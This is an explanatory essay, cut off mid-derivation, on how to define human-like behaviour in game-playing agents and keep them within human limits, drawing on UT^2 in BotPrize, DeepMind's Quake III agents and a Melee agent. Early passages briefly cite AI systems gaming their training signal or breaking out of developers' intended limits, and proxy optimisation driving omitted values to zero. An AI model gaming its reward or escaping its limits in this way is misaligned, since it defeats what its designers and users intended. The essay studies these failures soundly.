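# Defining human-like behaviour for optimised agents and keeping them within human limits

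## Why an agent trained to win does not behave like a person

A human-like agent is a computer program that acts in a game or simulation much as a person would. Game developers want such programs as opponents and teammates, designers of virtual training exercises want them to populate the scene, and engineers use them in place of human users to test interfaces. A program needs more than skill for these roles. Programs have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, often with moves that no person would have chosen.

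An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In most modern systems, that rule is a neural network. The *objective* is the quantity that training maximises, such as damage dealt or games won. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses some for breaking it. Evolution instead scores a population of networks by a measure called fitness, drops the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones. The *specification* is everything the designer supplies: the objective, any constraints, the interface through which the agent observes and acts, and the data.

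Neither training procedure contains any reference to people unless a designer adds one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy optimises the reward someone implemented, which may differ from the one they had in mind. A designer who writes "eliminate your enemies" probably pictures a player using a mouse, but the program has no hand to limit its aim. Jacob Schrum, one of the builders of the Unreal Tournament bot UT^2, says in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* that a bot with that goal alone will evolve perfect aim.

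Dharna and colleagues divide their cases of unwanted behaviour into those where a system games its training signal and those where it breaks out of its developers' intended limits. Perfect aim fits neither description very well. The bot has found no loophole, since its task is to shoot enemies, and the game allows it to aim at an exact angle. Nobody thought to specify how precisely a human hand can aim.

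In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person cares about, all of which draw on a limited common resource. The agent's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final. Their example is a recommendation site with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), whose squares may sum to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. An agent scored only on revenue and engagement will push those two to about 7.1 and the others to 0. Its score rises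 from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four, which the designer cares about, falls from 20 to 14.1.

The model applies to games when acting like a person uses up something the agent also needs to win, as being slow to shoot uses up time. It is less clear whether it explains the rapid camera shaking and spinning on the spot that Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, describes in agents trained on reward. These movements may not help the agent win, and may occur simply because they do not reduce the reward. Adding more attributes to the proxy would not guarantee a solution either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which optimising the proxy ends in catastrophe.

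### An invented example

The following shooter is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. An agent fires at an enemy while running at speed *v*. Its aiming error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s* degrees, and the shot hits if the error is under 1 degree in either direction. The enemy fires back and hits with probability 0.8/(1 + *v*), so a faster runner is harder to hit. The agent's payoff is its own chance of hitting minus the enemy's:

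payoff = [2Φ(1/*s*) − 1] − 0.8/(1 + *v*)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first agent has a fixed error of *s* = 0.1, and the second has an error that grows with speed, *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*v*.

| Speed *v* | Enemy's chance of hitting | Payoff, *s* = 0.1 | Agent's chance of hitting, *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*v* | Payoff, *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
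| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With *s* = 0.1, the margin of one degree is ten standard deviations, so practically every shot hits at any speed. Running then protects the agent without hurting its aim. If the game's top speed is 3, training will produce an agent that always runs at 3 and almost never misses.

When the error grows with speed, the best speed is about 0.7, where the agent hits with 76 per cent of its shots and the payoff is about 0.29. The agent therefore slows down to shoot, as a person would, although the objective has no term for slowing down. The objective and the optimiser are the same in both cases. The agent still differs from a person because nothing in the formula delays the shot, so it may fire on the same frame in which the enemy appears.

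### What people can do

The simplest measure of human speed is simple reaction time, the delay between a signal and a response when both are known in advance. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delay of the monitor and mouse. A typical person varied by about 40 milliseconds from one trial to the next. Earlier large studies reported means from 233 to 397 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment explains part of the difference, since hardware can add up to 100 milliseconds. The distribution has a steep left side and a long right tail. According to *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, values under 100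 milliseconds seem physiologically unreasonable and may come from anticipation or luck.

A reaction time of 231 milliseconds, or about 14 frames at 60 frames a second, applies to someone waiting for one known signal with a finger already on the button. Choosing among several responses takes longer, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number (Hick's law), and a player in a match also has to notice the enemy and aim. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that people playing a capture-the-flag version of Quake III took 559 milliseconds on average from first seeing an opponent to attempting a shot. The trained agents took 258 milliseconds, which is slower than the laboratory figure but less than half the human time in the game. A designer who uses the laboratory figure as an agent's minimum reaction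 time therefore still allows it to react much faster than people do in a match.

Aiming has its own regularity. Fitts's law, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, relates the time a person needs to reach a target to the target's distance and size:

*MT* = *a* + *b* log₂(1 + *D*/*W*)

*MT* is the movement time, *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is the target's width along the line of movement. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. *A Feedback Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme (FITTS) for Modeling Trajectory Variability* (2018) notes that Fitts himself used 2*D*/*W* inside the logarithm, and that no theory predicts *a* and *b*, so they have to be measured.

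Klar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour*, fitted movement time as *a* + *b* × the index of difficulty for one mouse user and found *a* = 0.46 seconds and *b* = 0.09 seconds per bit. For a target 20 pixels wide and 850 pixels away, the index of difficulty is log₂(43.5), or 5.44 bits, and the predicted time is 0.46 + 0.09 × 5.44 ≈ 0.95 seconds. For a target 100 pixels wide at the same distance, the index is 3.25 bits and the predicted time is about 0.75 seconds. These times are averages, and the fitted line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in that user's movement times, so an agent that always took exactly the predicted time would be far too regular.

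The same user's errors also varied with the width of the target. The end points of the movements had a standard deviation of about 19 pixels on the widest targets and about 5 on the narrowest, so the user was only as precise as the task demanded. A constant amount of random error is the easiest thing for a programmer to add, but it does not reproduce this variation.

First-person shooters show much the same trade-off, although in these games the mouse turns the whole view. *Mouse Sensitivity Effects in First-Person Targeting Tasks* (Boudaoud, Spjut and Kim, 2022) analysed 13 experienced players shooting at stationary targets between 0.57 and 9.15 degrees wide, a range that includes the invented two-degree enemy above. After the initial reaction, a shot typically took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and most players hit more than 85 per cent of the time. At higher mouse sensitivity, where the same hand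 movement turns the view further, players needed more small corrections before firing.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

Lin doubts that any single set of features is common to all human behaviour, and suggests that designers begin by excluding what is plainly not human. But people who call an agent human-like usually mean one of three things. An agent is *within human limits* if it does only what a human body and mind could do. It is *statistically human-like* if its actions have the same distribution as recorded human actions. It is *judged human* if people who watch it or play against it think it is a person.

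An agent can stay within human limits and still act in ways that people almost never do. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a move players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Anyone could have placed the stone there, but the move was wildly improbable by the statistics of human play at the time. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recounts in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the idea has since become part of ordinary Go knowledge.

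The reverse is possible too, at least if the statistics are coarse. Imagine a shooter bot that matches recorded players in turning speed, shots per minute and hit rate, but reads its enemies' positions from the game's memory and so tracks them through walls. It would seem statistically human-like if we compared only those overall figures, but comparing what players do *given what they can see* ought to reveal the difference. Klar and colleagues' simulated mouse user shows a milder form of the problem. It is indistinguishable from the human it imitates when measured by the slope *b*, but its constant *a* is 0.22 seconds, while the human's is 0.46.

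A player can stay within human limits and still be judged a bot. At the 2012 BotPrize, a contest in which players tag one another as human or bot, the two winning bots received a humanness rating of 52 per cent, while the human players averaged 40 per cent, UT Austin News reports.

### Where a constraint can sit

A designer can constrain an agent through its interface, its objective or human data, and the choice affects how the agent can respond to the constraint during training.

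An *interface constraint* limits what the agent can observe or do, through a delay, a cap on actions or added aiming error. The rule *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*v* in the invented shooter is an example. No amount of training lets the agent bypass the constraint, but it restricts only the abilities that the designer listed, and a capable agent may recover part of what it lost. Klar and colleagues gave their simulated user a perceptual delay of 100 milliseconds, and it compensated by predicting the cursor's present position from its own past actions. They deliberately left it uncertain about how the mouse and the button respond, because with exact knowledge it could have predicted the movement perfectly and performed at a superhuman level despite the delay.

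A constraint in the objective usually takes the form of a *behavioural cost*, a penalty for something measurable that people do not do. For the earlier shooter with perfect aim, subtracting *c* × *v* from the payoff penalises running, and the best speed *v* then satisfies (1 + *v*)² = 0.8/*c*. When *c* is 0.05, that speed is 3 and the agent runs at full speed, as before. At 0.2 the speed drops to 1, and at 0.8 the agent stands still. The designer has to find the right value of *c*, and the agent will still do what is penalised whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Its aim remains perfect at every value of *c* because the penalty applies only to running.

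The remaining option is to train a policy on recordings of people to predict what they do, so that nobody has to list human habits in advance. The agent in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), which learned from recorded play, sometimes pauses halfway through a turn as if its mouse had reached the edge of a mouse pad. A designer would probably not have thought to include that pause. The agent is also weak where the recordings are sparse, and finds its way badly in a corner of the map that human players rarely visit. A policy trained this way can serve as the finished agent or as a *human reference policy*, from which a second agent may depart only by a limited amount while it trains to win. The designer must again choose a number for that limit.

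## The Unreal Tournament bot UT^2 and its limited aim

Between 2008 and 2012, a team at the University of Texas at Austin entered a series of bots in BotPrize, a contest for programs that could pass as human players of the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. The last, UT^2, shared the main prize. Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen evolved its fighting behaviour for success in combat but limited how accurately it could shoot. UT^2 is therefore an early working example of an interface constraint. It was built before deep reinforcement learning was applied to shooters, and it used small neural networks and many hand-written rules.

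Schrum told UT Austin News that "a great deal of the challenge is in defining what 'human-like' is". Once designers have a definition, he said, they have to constrain the networks so that they evolve towards it. BotPrize supplied a rough definition, since a bot won if the people who played against it judged it human. But a verdict at the end of a match gives a programmer little guidance, and the team had to guess which behaviours would lead players to judge the bot human.

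### The contest and its judging gun

The first BotPrize took place in Perth in December 2008. Its organiser, Philip Hingston, put each judge in a ten-minute match with one person and one bot and asked the judge to rate both. To pass, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human. No bot passed, and every person received a higher average rating than every bot, as Hingston (2009) reports in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*. That year's Texas entry averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. One judge wrote that it moved well but never missed with weapons that hit instantly.

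*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes how judging became part of the game for the 2010 contest. Players, including bots, carried a judging gun with two firing modes, one for shooting suspected bots and one for shooting suspected humans. A correct verdict killed the opponent and earned 10 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary kill. A wrong verdict killed the shooter, who lost 10 points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, and its two modes looked and sounded the same, so bystanders couldn't tell which verdict the shooter had chosen. A player's *humanness rating* was the percentage of verdicts on that player that were "human", and the main prize now required a rating of 50 per cent.

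If a player's verdict is right with probability *p*, the expected gain from firing the gun is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points,

leaving aside the time that a dead player loses. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *Botprize 2010*, give the accuracy of the players' verdicts that year. The best human judge was right 78.6 per cent of the time, which is worth 5.7 points a shot, or nearly six ordinary kills. The least accurate human judge, at 54.8 per cent, gained about 1 point a shot. UT^2 was right only 45.7 per cent of the time and so lost about 0.9 points whenever it gave a verdict. People in this contest had a good reason to stop fighting and study their opponents, and they have no such reason in an ordinary match.

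### How the fighting behaviour evolved

*UT^2*, a 2011 conference paper by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the version of the bot they prepared for that year's contest. On each decision cycle, the bot checks eleven modules in order and runs the first one whose conditions hold. Escaping when stuck comes first, followed by fetching weapons and valuable items, judging opponents and observing them. The battle module is eighth and is the only one that contains an evolved network.

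The network's inputs covered the positions of enemies and walls, the properties of the current weapon and any items nearby. Evolution began with networks in which a few inputs connected directly to the outputs. A mutation could change the strength of a connection, add a connection or insert a new node, so a network became more complicated only over many generations. Some connections carried a signal to the next time step, which gave the network a short memory.

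Each network fought one of the game's built-in bots in a small arena, where they would spend most of their time in combat. The team scored the network on three objectives: damage dealt, damage received and the number of collisions with walls and other parts of the level. The 2010 version used six objectives, including shooting accuracy and how much a network's behaviour differed from the rest of the population's. The team dropped three because the selection algorithm, NSGA-II, is poor at distinguishing solutions when there are many objectives.

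NSGA-II never adds the scores together. It compares networks by *dominance*: one network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take three networks with invented scores:

| Network | Damage dealt | Damage received | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| B | 250 | 120 | 4 |
| C | 240 | 150 | 6 |

B dominates C because it deals more damage, takes less and hits fewer walls. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A deals more damage but also takes more. A and B form the first layer, known as the Pareto front, and C falls into the second. The algorithm pools the parents with their mutated offspring, sorts them all into layers and keeps networks from the top layer downwards until it has enough parents for the next generation. Within a layer, it first keeps those whose scores lie far from their neighbours' scores. This produces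 a range of networks, some reckless and some cautious, from which the team chose the final one, favouring a high score in the game.

None of the three objectives refers to people. Hingston had suggested a more direct objective when he introduced the judging gun, in which a bot's fitness would be the proportion of players' verdicts that tagged it as human. He sketched a population of five such bots, each of which would mutate after about five verdicts. This method needs many verdicts from human judges. In the whole 2010 contest, human players gave 33 verdicts on UT^2, enough to score six bots at that rate. Damage and collisions can be measured automatically, and the built-in opponent can play indefinitely.

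### Rules that block or force a move

The network chooses among six movements: approach the opponent, retreat, strafe (step sideways) left, strafe right, go to the nearest item, or stand still. Another output controls jumping. A script selects the opponent, and the bot faces that opponent throughout. The network also decided when to shoot in the 2010 version, but in the 2011 version a rule favours shooting whenever there is a target.

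Between the network and the game sits a set of *action filters*, rules that can block a movement or force one on the bot whatever the network prefers. If two rules conflict, blocking takes precedence. Schrum and colleagues wrote them from their own knowledge of what players consider human-like or bot-like. The 2011 paper lists these:

| Movement | The filters block it when | The filters force it when |
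|---|---|---|
| Go to item | the item is of no use | – |
| Retreat | a wall is directly behind the bot | – |
| Approach | the bot is very close, or in range with a sniping weapon, or in range with a rocket launcher while the opponent is not retreating | the bot is charging a particular weapon, the Bio-Rifle |
| Strafe | the bot is extremely close to the opponent | a wall is close on the opposite side |
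| Stand still | an enemy threatens the bot at close range, or the bot is far away with a weapon that works only at close range | the bot is sniping from afar or from high ground, or has a suitable weapon and is under no threat (with some further conditions) |

A bot on a rooftop with a sniping weapon and no enemy near will stand still whatever its network computes. In other situations, the filters leave the network more than one option. If the bot is under fire at medium range, holds a rocket launcher and has a wall at its back, and its opponent is standing firm, the filters rule out approaching and retreating but allow strafing, standing still and running for an item.

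Most of these rules prevent foolish behaviour, such as backing into a wall or standing motionless in front of an attacker, rather than remove a superhuman ability. Strong human players avoid both mistakes, and a network evolved to win might well learn to do so without a rule.

The limit on aim does take away an advantage. The program lowers the bot's accuracy depending on how much the bot and its target are moving and how far apart they are. As in the invented shooter, a network that moves constantly then hits less often and is less likely to survive selection. In a later poster, *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen write that the limit discourages the evolution of inhuman aiming skill. However, the 2011 paper gives no numbers for the reduction, so we cannot compare it with measurements of how speed affects people's aim.

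Schrum's remark that a bot will evolve perfect aim does not quite apply to UT^2, because none of its network's outputs controls the direction of the gun, so the network could not have evolved better or worse aim. The bots' precision came from the software, since bots in the contest received information about other players as data and sent commands back. The Texas bot of 2008 chose its weapons from tables of expected damage and accuracy, without any evolved network, and a judge still found its aim perfect. If UT^2 had had perfect aim during evolution, it could still have evolved a style of fighting that depended on it, which is a good reason to limit aim during evolution rather than afterwards.

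### Replayed routes and watching opponents

UT^2 explores by following *human traces*, which are recordings of where human players went in each level and when. The team did not evolve this behaviour. The players made the recordings alone in the level, running around and collecting items, because the erratic movement of a fight would look odd if the bot repeated it in an empty corridor. The program cut a recording wherever the player died or the positions jumped, and discarded pieces that were too short to use.

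To replay a trace, the bot finds one that passes near its current position and heads for a point on it. It keeps estimating how far it can travel in one decision cycle and picks the next points accordingly, which makes the movement smoother than visiting every recorded point. When the bot is stuck, it first tries a scripted response, such as moving away from a wall or dodging out from under a lift. After repeated failures it looks for a human trace, and if that fails too it acts at random.

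Schrum and colleagues tested the traces in ten runs under each of four conditions: no traces, traces only for getting unstuck, traces only for exploring, and both. When it used both, the bot generally spent the least time stuck, and the team thought it also looked most human. Getting stuck matters a lot because players quickly recognise it as a bot's mistake. But the method requires recordings from every level the bot will play, and Unreal Tournament players make their own levels.

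The traces also introduced wall collisions, a human habit that the objectives discouraged. The battle network lost fitness for them during evolution, but the bot may bump into walls freely when following a trace because, as the team noted in their slides, people often do so without any trouble.

The module for observing others came from experience with the judging gun. In 2010 the team saw that human players liked to watch from rooftops or through a sniper scope before giving a verdict, and their bot had no equivalent behaviour. In the 2011 version, the module takes over when the bot sees an opponent it has not yet judged and nobody is threatening it. The bot stands still if the opponent is near enough, follows if the opponent moves away, and fights if anyone attacks. A counter rises while the opponent ignores the bot, and when the counter passes a threshold, the bot decides on a verdict.

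The bot does all this without understanding its opponent. Its verdicts are mostly random draws, weighted by what it has seen so far and by the assumption that the match contains equal numbers of people and bots. The 2012 poster describes the bot as pretending to play the judging game. An objective based on damage and collisions would never have produced this behaviour, because a fighter gains nothing by standing and looking. As another example, Schrum told UT Austin News that people with a grudge will chase one opponent even when it harms their chances, and that the team could copy that too.

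### The scores

In 2010 UT^2 came second among five bots with a rating of 27.3 per cent. All seven human players scored higher. According to New Atlas, the best bot's rating in 2011 was 37.5 per cent. In 2012 UT^2 and MirrorBot both passed 50 per cent and split the 7,000-dollar prize.

| Contest | Player | Humanness rating | "Human" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Highest-rated person | 80.0% | 8 of 10 |
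| 2010 | Lowest-rated person | 35.5% | – |
| 2010 | The game's built-in bots | 35.4% | – |
| 2010 | Conscious-Robots (best entry) | 31.8% | 14 of 44 |
| 2010 | UT^2 | 27.3% | 9 of 33 |
| 2012 | MirrorBot | 52.2% | 12 of 23 |
| 2012 | UT^2 | 51.9% | 14 of 27 |
| 2012 | ICE-CIG2012 (third) | 36.0% | – |
| 2012 | Human players, average | about 40% | – |

The 2012 poster gives the ratings and the totals of 23 and 27, from which the numbers of "human" verdicts follow.

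### What looked like a bot

The judges' comments are in some ways more useful than the scores. In 2011 slides that share the paper's title, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen list what judges had found bot-like: firing too soon after first seeing an enemy, staying locked onto a target while dodging, jumping often, knowing the level too well, attacking with inferior weapons and aiming too well most of the time. Human-like players watched others, ran past enemies without shooting, stopped to shoot and were "incredibly poor" at tracking a target.

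Some of the judges' comments support the design, since the aim limit rewards stopping to shoot, which they listed as a human habit. Others count against it. Schrum and colleagues had the bot face its opponent at all times because they thought this made it seem focused in a human way, but judges took a constant lock on the target as evidence of a machine. The 2011 version also favoured shooting whenever it had a target, and the filters listed in the paper include no delay between seeing an enemy and firing. Hingston reports that another team's bot, sqlitebot, which won the 2009 contest, had already delayed its responses deliberately.

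The judges also did not apply a stable standard. In 2008 they associated aggression with people and a lack of it with bots, but aggression with a poor weapon appears as a bot-like trait in the later list. One judge found one of the five human players in 2008 "too fast and perfect". Hingston found that judges were sometimes unwilling to believe a person could be so skilled, and that bot makers often fooled them simply by building in errors. An aim limit that makes a bot miss often enough may therefore help it pass as human, even if its aim is unlike any real player's.

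### How much did the filters do?

After UT^2 won a warm-up contest in 2012, Miikkulainen told UTCS, the university's computer science department, that "a network that was evolved to be good also acted much like humans do". He concluded that the team did not need to also optimise for similarity to recorded human play. If this were true in general, designers could get human-like behaviour by training for skill.

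In the 2011 paper, however, Schrum and colleagues write that evolved behaviour is "generally not inherently human-like", and that they enforce human-like tendencies through the way the program interprets the network's outputs. In their slides from the same year, they describe the final combat behaviour as highly constrained.

The two statements are compatible if Miikkulainen meant a network evolved inside the constraints. His finding is then much narrower. Given six sensible moves, a fixed gaze, a script for choosing opponents, limited aim and rules against the most obvious blunders, a network that fights well will also look fairly human in a fight. This is still useful because the team did not have to label or train on human combat data. But the constraints had already ruled out most of the ways a good fighter could look inhuman.

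An experiment could separate the contributions of the evolved network and the filters. Judges would play against the original UT^2, a version with the same network but no filters, and a version that kept the filters but picked its moves at random. If they rated the random version nearly as human as the original, evolution would have added little to how human the bot seemed. In 2010 the team planned to compare their network with a random selector of moves and to disable individual actions, but they described these experiments as tests of fighting ability.

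The rise from 27 to 52 per cent doesn't show what made the bot seem human, because too much changed between the two contests. The team evolved a new network with fewer objectives, added filters, extended the use of human traces and introduced the observing module. According to UTCS, the team also studied human subjects to learn what judges based their decisions on. UTCS also says that neural networks controlled weapon selection and shooting as well as movement, but in the 2011 paper a rule controls shooting, and according to the 2012 poster distance constrained the choice of weapon. On the published evidence, I would attribute most of the human-like impression to the rules and recordings. That fits the architecture, in which the evolved network runs only when seven other modules have nothing to do.

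### What a rating of 52 per cent measures

UT^2's rating is based on 27 verdicts and MirrorBot's on 23, so one different verdict would have put either bot at 48 per cent, below the target. If we treat the verdicts on UT^2 as independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its rating runs from about 34 to 69 per cent, which includes the human average of 40 per cent. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the result was no fluke, and he had some reason to say so, because two bots passed in the same contest, both well ahead of the third, and UT^2 had also won the warm-up. There is fairly good evidence that the bots had improved, but only weak evidence that they outscored people.

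Even with thousands of verdicts, a score above the human average would not mean that a bot was more human than people. If a bot behaved exactly like the human players, judges could not tell them apart and would give both the same rating, 40 per cent. A reliably higher rating would mean that judges could tell the two apart but were choosing wrongly, because the bot matched their idea of a human player better than the human players did.

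The average human rating also varies between contests. The seven people in the 2010 contest averaged 50 per cent, so a rating of 52 would have been ordinary that year, and in 2012 the average person fell short of the target set for bots. Some groups of judges may have been more suspicious than others. The task also matters, because in 2008 the people being judged were playing to win an ordinary match, but from 2010 they were also judges and spent part of their time watching, testing and setting traps. In their 2011 slides, Schrum and colleagues ask whether human-like should mean "judge-like", and whether bots that stop to observe become more human-like but play less well.

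The bots that come with Unreal Tournament are a useful comparison because nobody wrote them for this contest. One or two took part in each session in 2010. The team's slides put their rating at 35.3982 per cent, higher than all five entries and 0.1 percentage points below the lowest-rated person. Forty "human" verdicts out of 113 would give that figure, so it probably rests on more evidence than UT^2's winning score. In slides from 2012, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen write that "native bots are still most human".

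Schrum and colleagues call the built-in bots challenging, and Jiménez, Mora and Fernández-Leiva, in *Evolutionary Interactive Bot for the FPS Unreal Tournament 2004*, used them at the highest difficulty to train a later contestant, so we should not conclude that weak play impressed the judges. Two other explanations seem more likely. The built-in bots never fired the judging gun, so they could not give themselves away by using it badly, and the winning entry of 2010 did not use it either. They also ran inside the game itself, whereas the entries depended on an interface that reported sightings of other players only once or twice a second in 2008. The team wondered in 2012 whether this interface was holding the entries back.

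### MirrorBot

MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, took a different approach with the same judges by copying its opponents' behaviour. According to Jiménez and colleagues, the bot imitates a judge who comes near, and its reactions look human to the judge because a human has just produced them. In *MirrorBot*, Polceanu argues that this mirroring helped raise the bot's rating.

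The Texas team had considered something similar. After the 2010 contest they suspected that judges expected opponents to match their own level of dodging, aggression and skill. For 2011 they gave the battle network inputs that estimated which of six movements an opponent was making, so that mimicry could evolve if it proved useful in combat. But no objective rewarded resemblance, and the network evolved against a built-in bot, so any copying it learned would have been practised on a bot rather than a person. Polceanu programmed the copying directly and applied it to the judges.

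Copying the nearest person avoids having to define human-like behaviour in advance. But MirrorBot behaves like a human only when it has a human to copy, and Jiménez and colleagues note that the technique is of no use against another bot. A developer who wants to fill a level with believable characters would need another method for most of them.

In 2014 the contest added outside judges, recruited online, who assessed the players without taking part in the matches. MirrorBot won again, but its rating stayed below 50 per cent. Jiménez and colleagues attributed this to the harder evaluation. Part of the reason may be that the bot could not mirror the movements of judges who were not playing.

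## Reaction time and accuracy in Quake III, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Dota 2

The builders of UT^2 limited its aim during evolution but published no figures for the limit. Between 2017 and 2019, three projects that applied deep reinforcement learning to fast games did publish figures, both for their agents' speed and accuracy and for the limits they imposed. DeepMind trained agents for Quake III and then weakened them to see how much their aim mattered. A small group based at MIT trained agents for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* with a human-like delay from the start. OpenAI also trained its agent for the team game Dota 2 with a delay, partly because the delay saved computing time.

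### How fast and accurate the Quake III agents were

In capture the flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. Hitting an opponent with a shot "tags" that player, who has to start again from base. The agents received the game's points and images of the screen, but their interface was in some ways worse than a person's. They saw 15 images a second, each 84 by 84 pixels, while people saw 60 sharper ones. The agents could also turn only by a few fixed amounts. People were therefore better at long range. Opponents more than five map units away made up 17 per cent of people's tags and 0.5 per cent of the agents' tags.

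Reaction time is harder to measure in a match than in a laboratory, because a player may already be turning or shooting when an opponent comes into view. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* therefore uses a proxy, the time from when an opponent first enters the player's 90-degree field of view to each of three later events. It excludes opponents more than 1.5 map units away.

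| Average time from the opponent's first appearance until | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| the opponent is within a 10-degree cone at the centre of view | under 200 ms | under 200 ms |
| the player shoots while the opponent is in the cone | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| a shot succeeds | 233 ms | 627 ms |

The agents' successful shots came earlier on average than their attempts, probably because the two averages cover different encounters and an opponent who appears straight ahead is quicker and easier to hit. The human figure of 559 milliseconds includes any time a player spent deciding whether to shoot, so it is not a physical limit. Stronger agents responded faster than weaker ones, but the researchers found no significant difference between strong and average human players.

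The agents were also more accurate. They succeeded in 80 per cent of their valid attempts to tag an opponent, compared with 48 per cent for people.

### Weakening the agents after training

To test how much the agents relied on their aim, the researchers made the game discard some of the agents' tags at random, without retraining the networks. If a discarded tag still counts as an attempt, discarding 40 per cent of them lowers accuracy from 80 to 48 per cent. Against scripted bots of medium skill, the agents won almost every match at full accuracy and about 90 per cent of matches at 40 per cent accuracy, which is below human accuracy.

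At human accuracy, the agents were still more likely to win than people, although their average margin in flags was about the same. Steadier results from the agents could explain this. Winning four matches by three flags each gives the same average margin as winning two by eight and losing two by two, but twice as many wins.

The test shows that better accuracy was only part of the agents' advantage. It cannot show how an agent would play if it had been only 48 per cent accurate throughout training. The weakened agents had learned which fights to pick while four in five of their shots were hitting, and they had no chance to adjust by becoming more cautious. The researchers therefore describe the results as a lower bound on what agents with such limits could achieve.

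The test also does not make the agents miss as people do. People miss more often when the target is small or when they hurry. The game was equally likely to discard an easy tag or a difficult one, so a spectator would see some perfectly aimed shots have no effect.

The researchers used the same method to study speed. An agent whose first tag disappears has to shoot again, which raises its average time to a successful tag. The agents' win probability against the bots did not change when this time rose to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds.

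These results are weaker evidence about human reaction times than they appear to be. The corresponding human time is 627 milliseconds, much slower than the slowest setting the researchers report, and they acknowledge that the method stopped being a useful proxy once it discarded more than nine tags in ten. Discarding shots also differs from delaying them, because an agent that keeps half its tags still succeeds at full speed on about half its first good shots. The slowed agents were also less accurate, so the fall to 85 per cent may be due to either slower reactions or lower accuracy.

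### A Melee agent that reacted in two frames

Nintendo released *Super Smash Bros. Melee* for its GameCube console in 2001. Two players try to knock each other off a platform, and in tournaments the first to do so four times wins. The game runs at 60 frames a second, fast enough to push people to the limits of their reaction time. Professional players sometimes listen for a sound instead of watching for a movement, because people react somewhat faster to sounds.

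*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent trained by playing against earlier versions of itself. It read the players' positions, speeds and current moves directly from the game's memory. The researchers took it to two major tournaments, and their table of results lists ten ranked professionals, all of whom lost more lives to the agent than they took from it, for a combined score of 65 to 36. One of the ten, Dustin White, who plays under the name Gravy, told Quartz that the agent was "definitely godlike" (*A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp*).

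Another player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. But the main criticism was that it reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. Firoiu and his co-authors replied that their agent's character, Captain Falcon, was perhaps the worst of the popular characters for exploiting fast reactions, since his attacks take about 15 frames to become active. Some other characters can hit on the next frame.

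One way to slow such an agent is to let it act less often. The group could not reduce the rate of actions much, because some ordinary moves need precise timing. To make certain characters do a short hop, for example, a player must release the jump button within two frames of pressing it. People can do this because they plan both movements in advance, even though they cannot react to anything that quickly. A delay between choosing an action and carrying it out prevents instant reactions but still allows this kind of timing.

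The 2017 group trained fairly strong agents with a delay of two or four frames, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten. They suspected that the drop came less from the handicap itself than from its effect on training. A delay puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder to learn which actions deserve the credit.

### What a fixed delay does to the problem

In a second paper, *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) studied delay. They placed a queue of *d* actions between the agent and the game. At each step, the agent adds a new action to the back and the game carries out the one at the front. The action *a*ₜ, chosen at step *t*, therefore takes effect at step *t* + *d*, when the observation it responds to is *d* steps old.

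The agent observes the state *s*ₜ but needs an action that suits the later state *s*ₜ₊d. What happens in between depends partly on the *d* actions already in the queue, which the agent can no longer withdraw. A character who is standing still with a jump in the queue will soon be in the air, and one with a block in the queue will not, although both look the same now. The agent therefore needs the old observation together with its last *d* actions:

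(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋d, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

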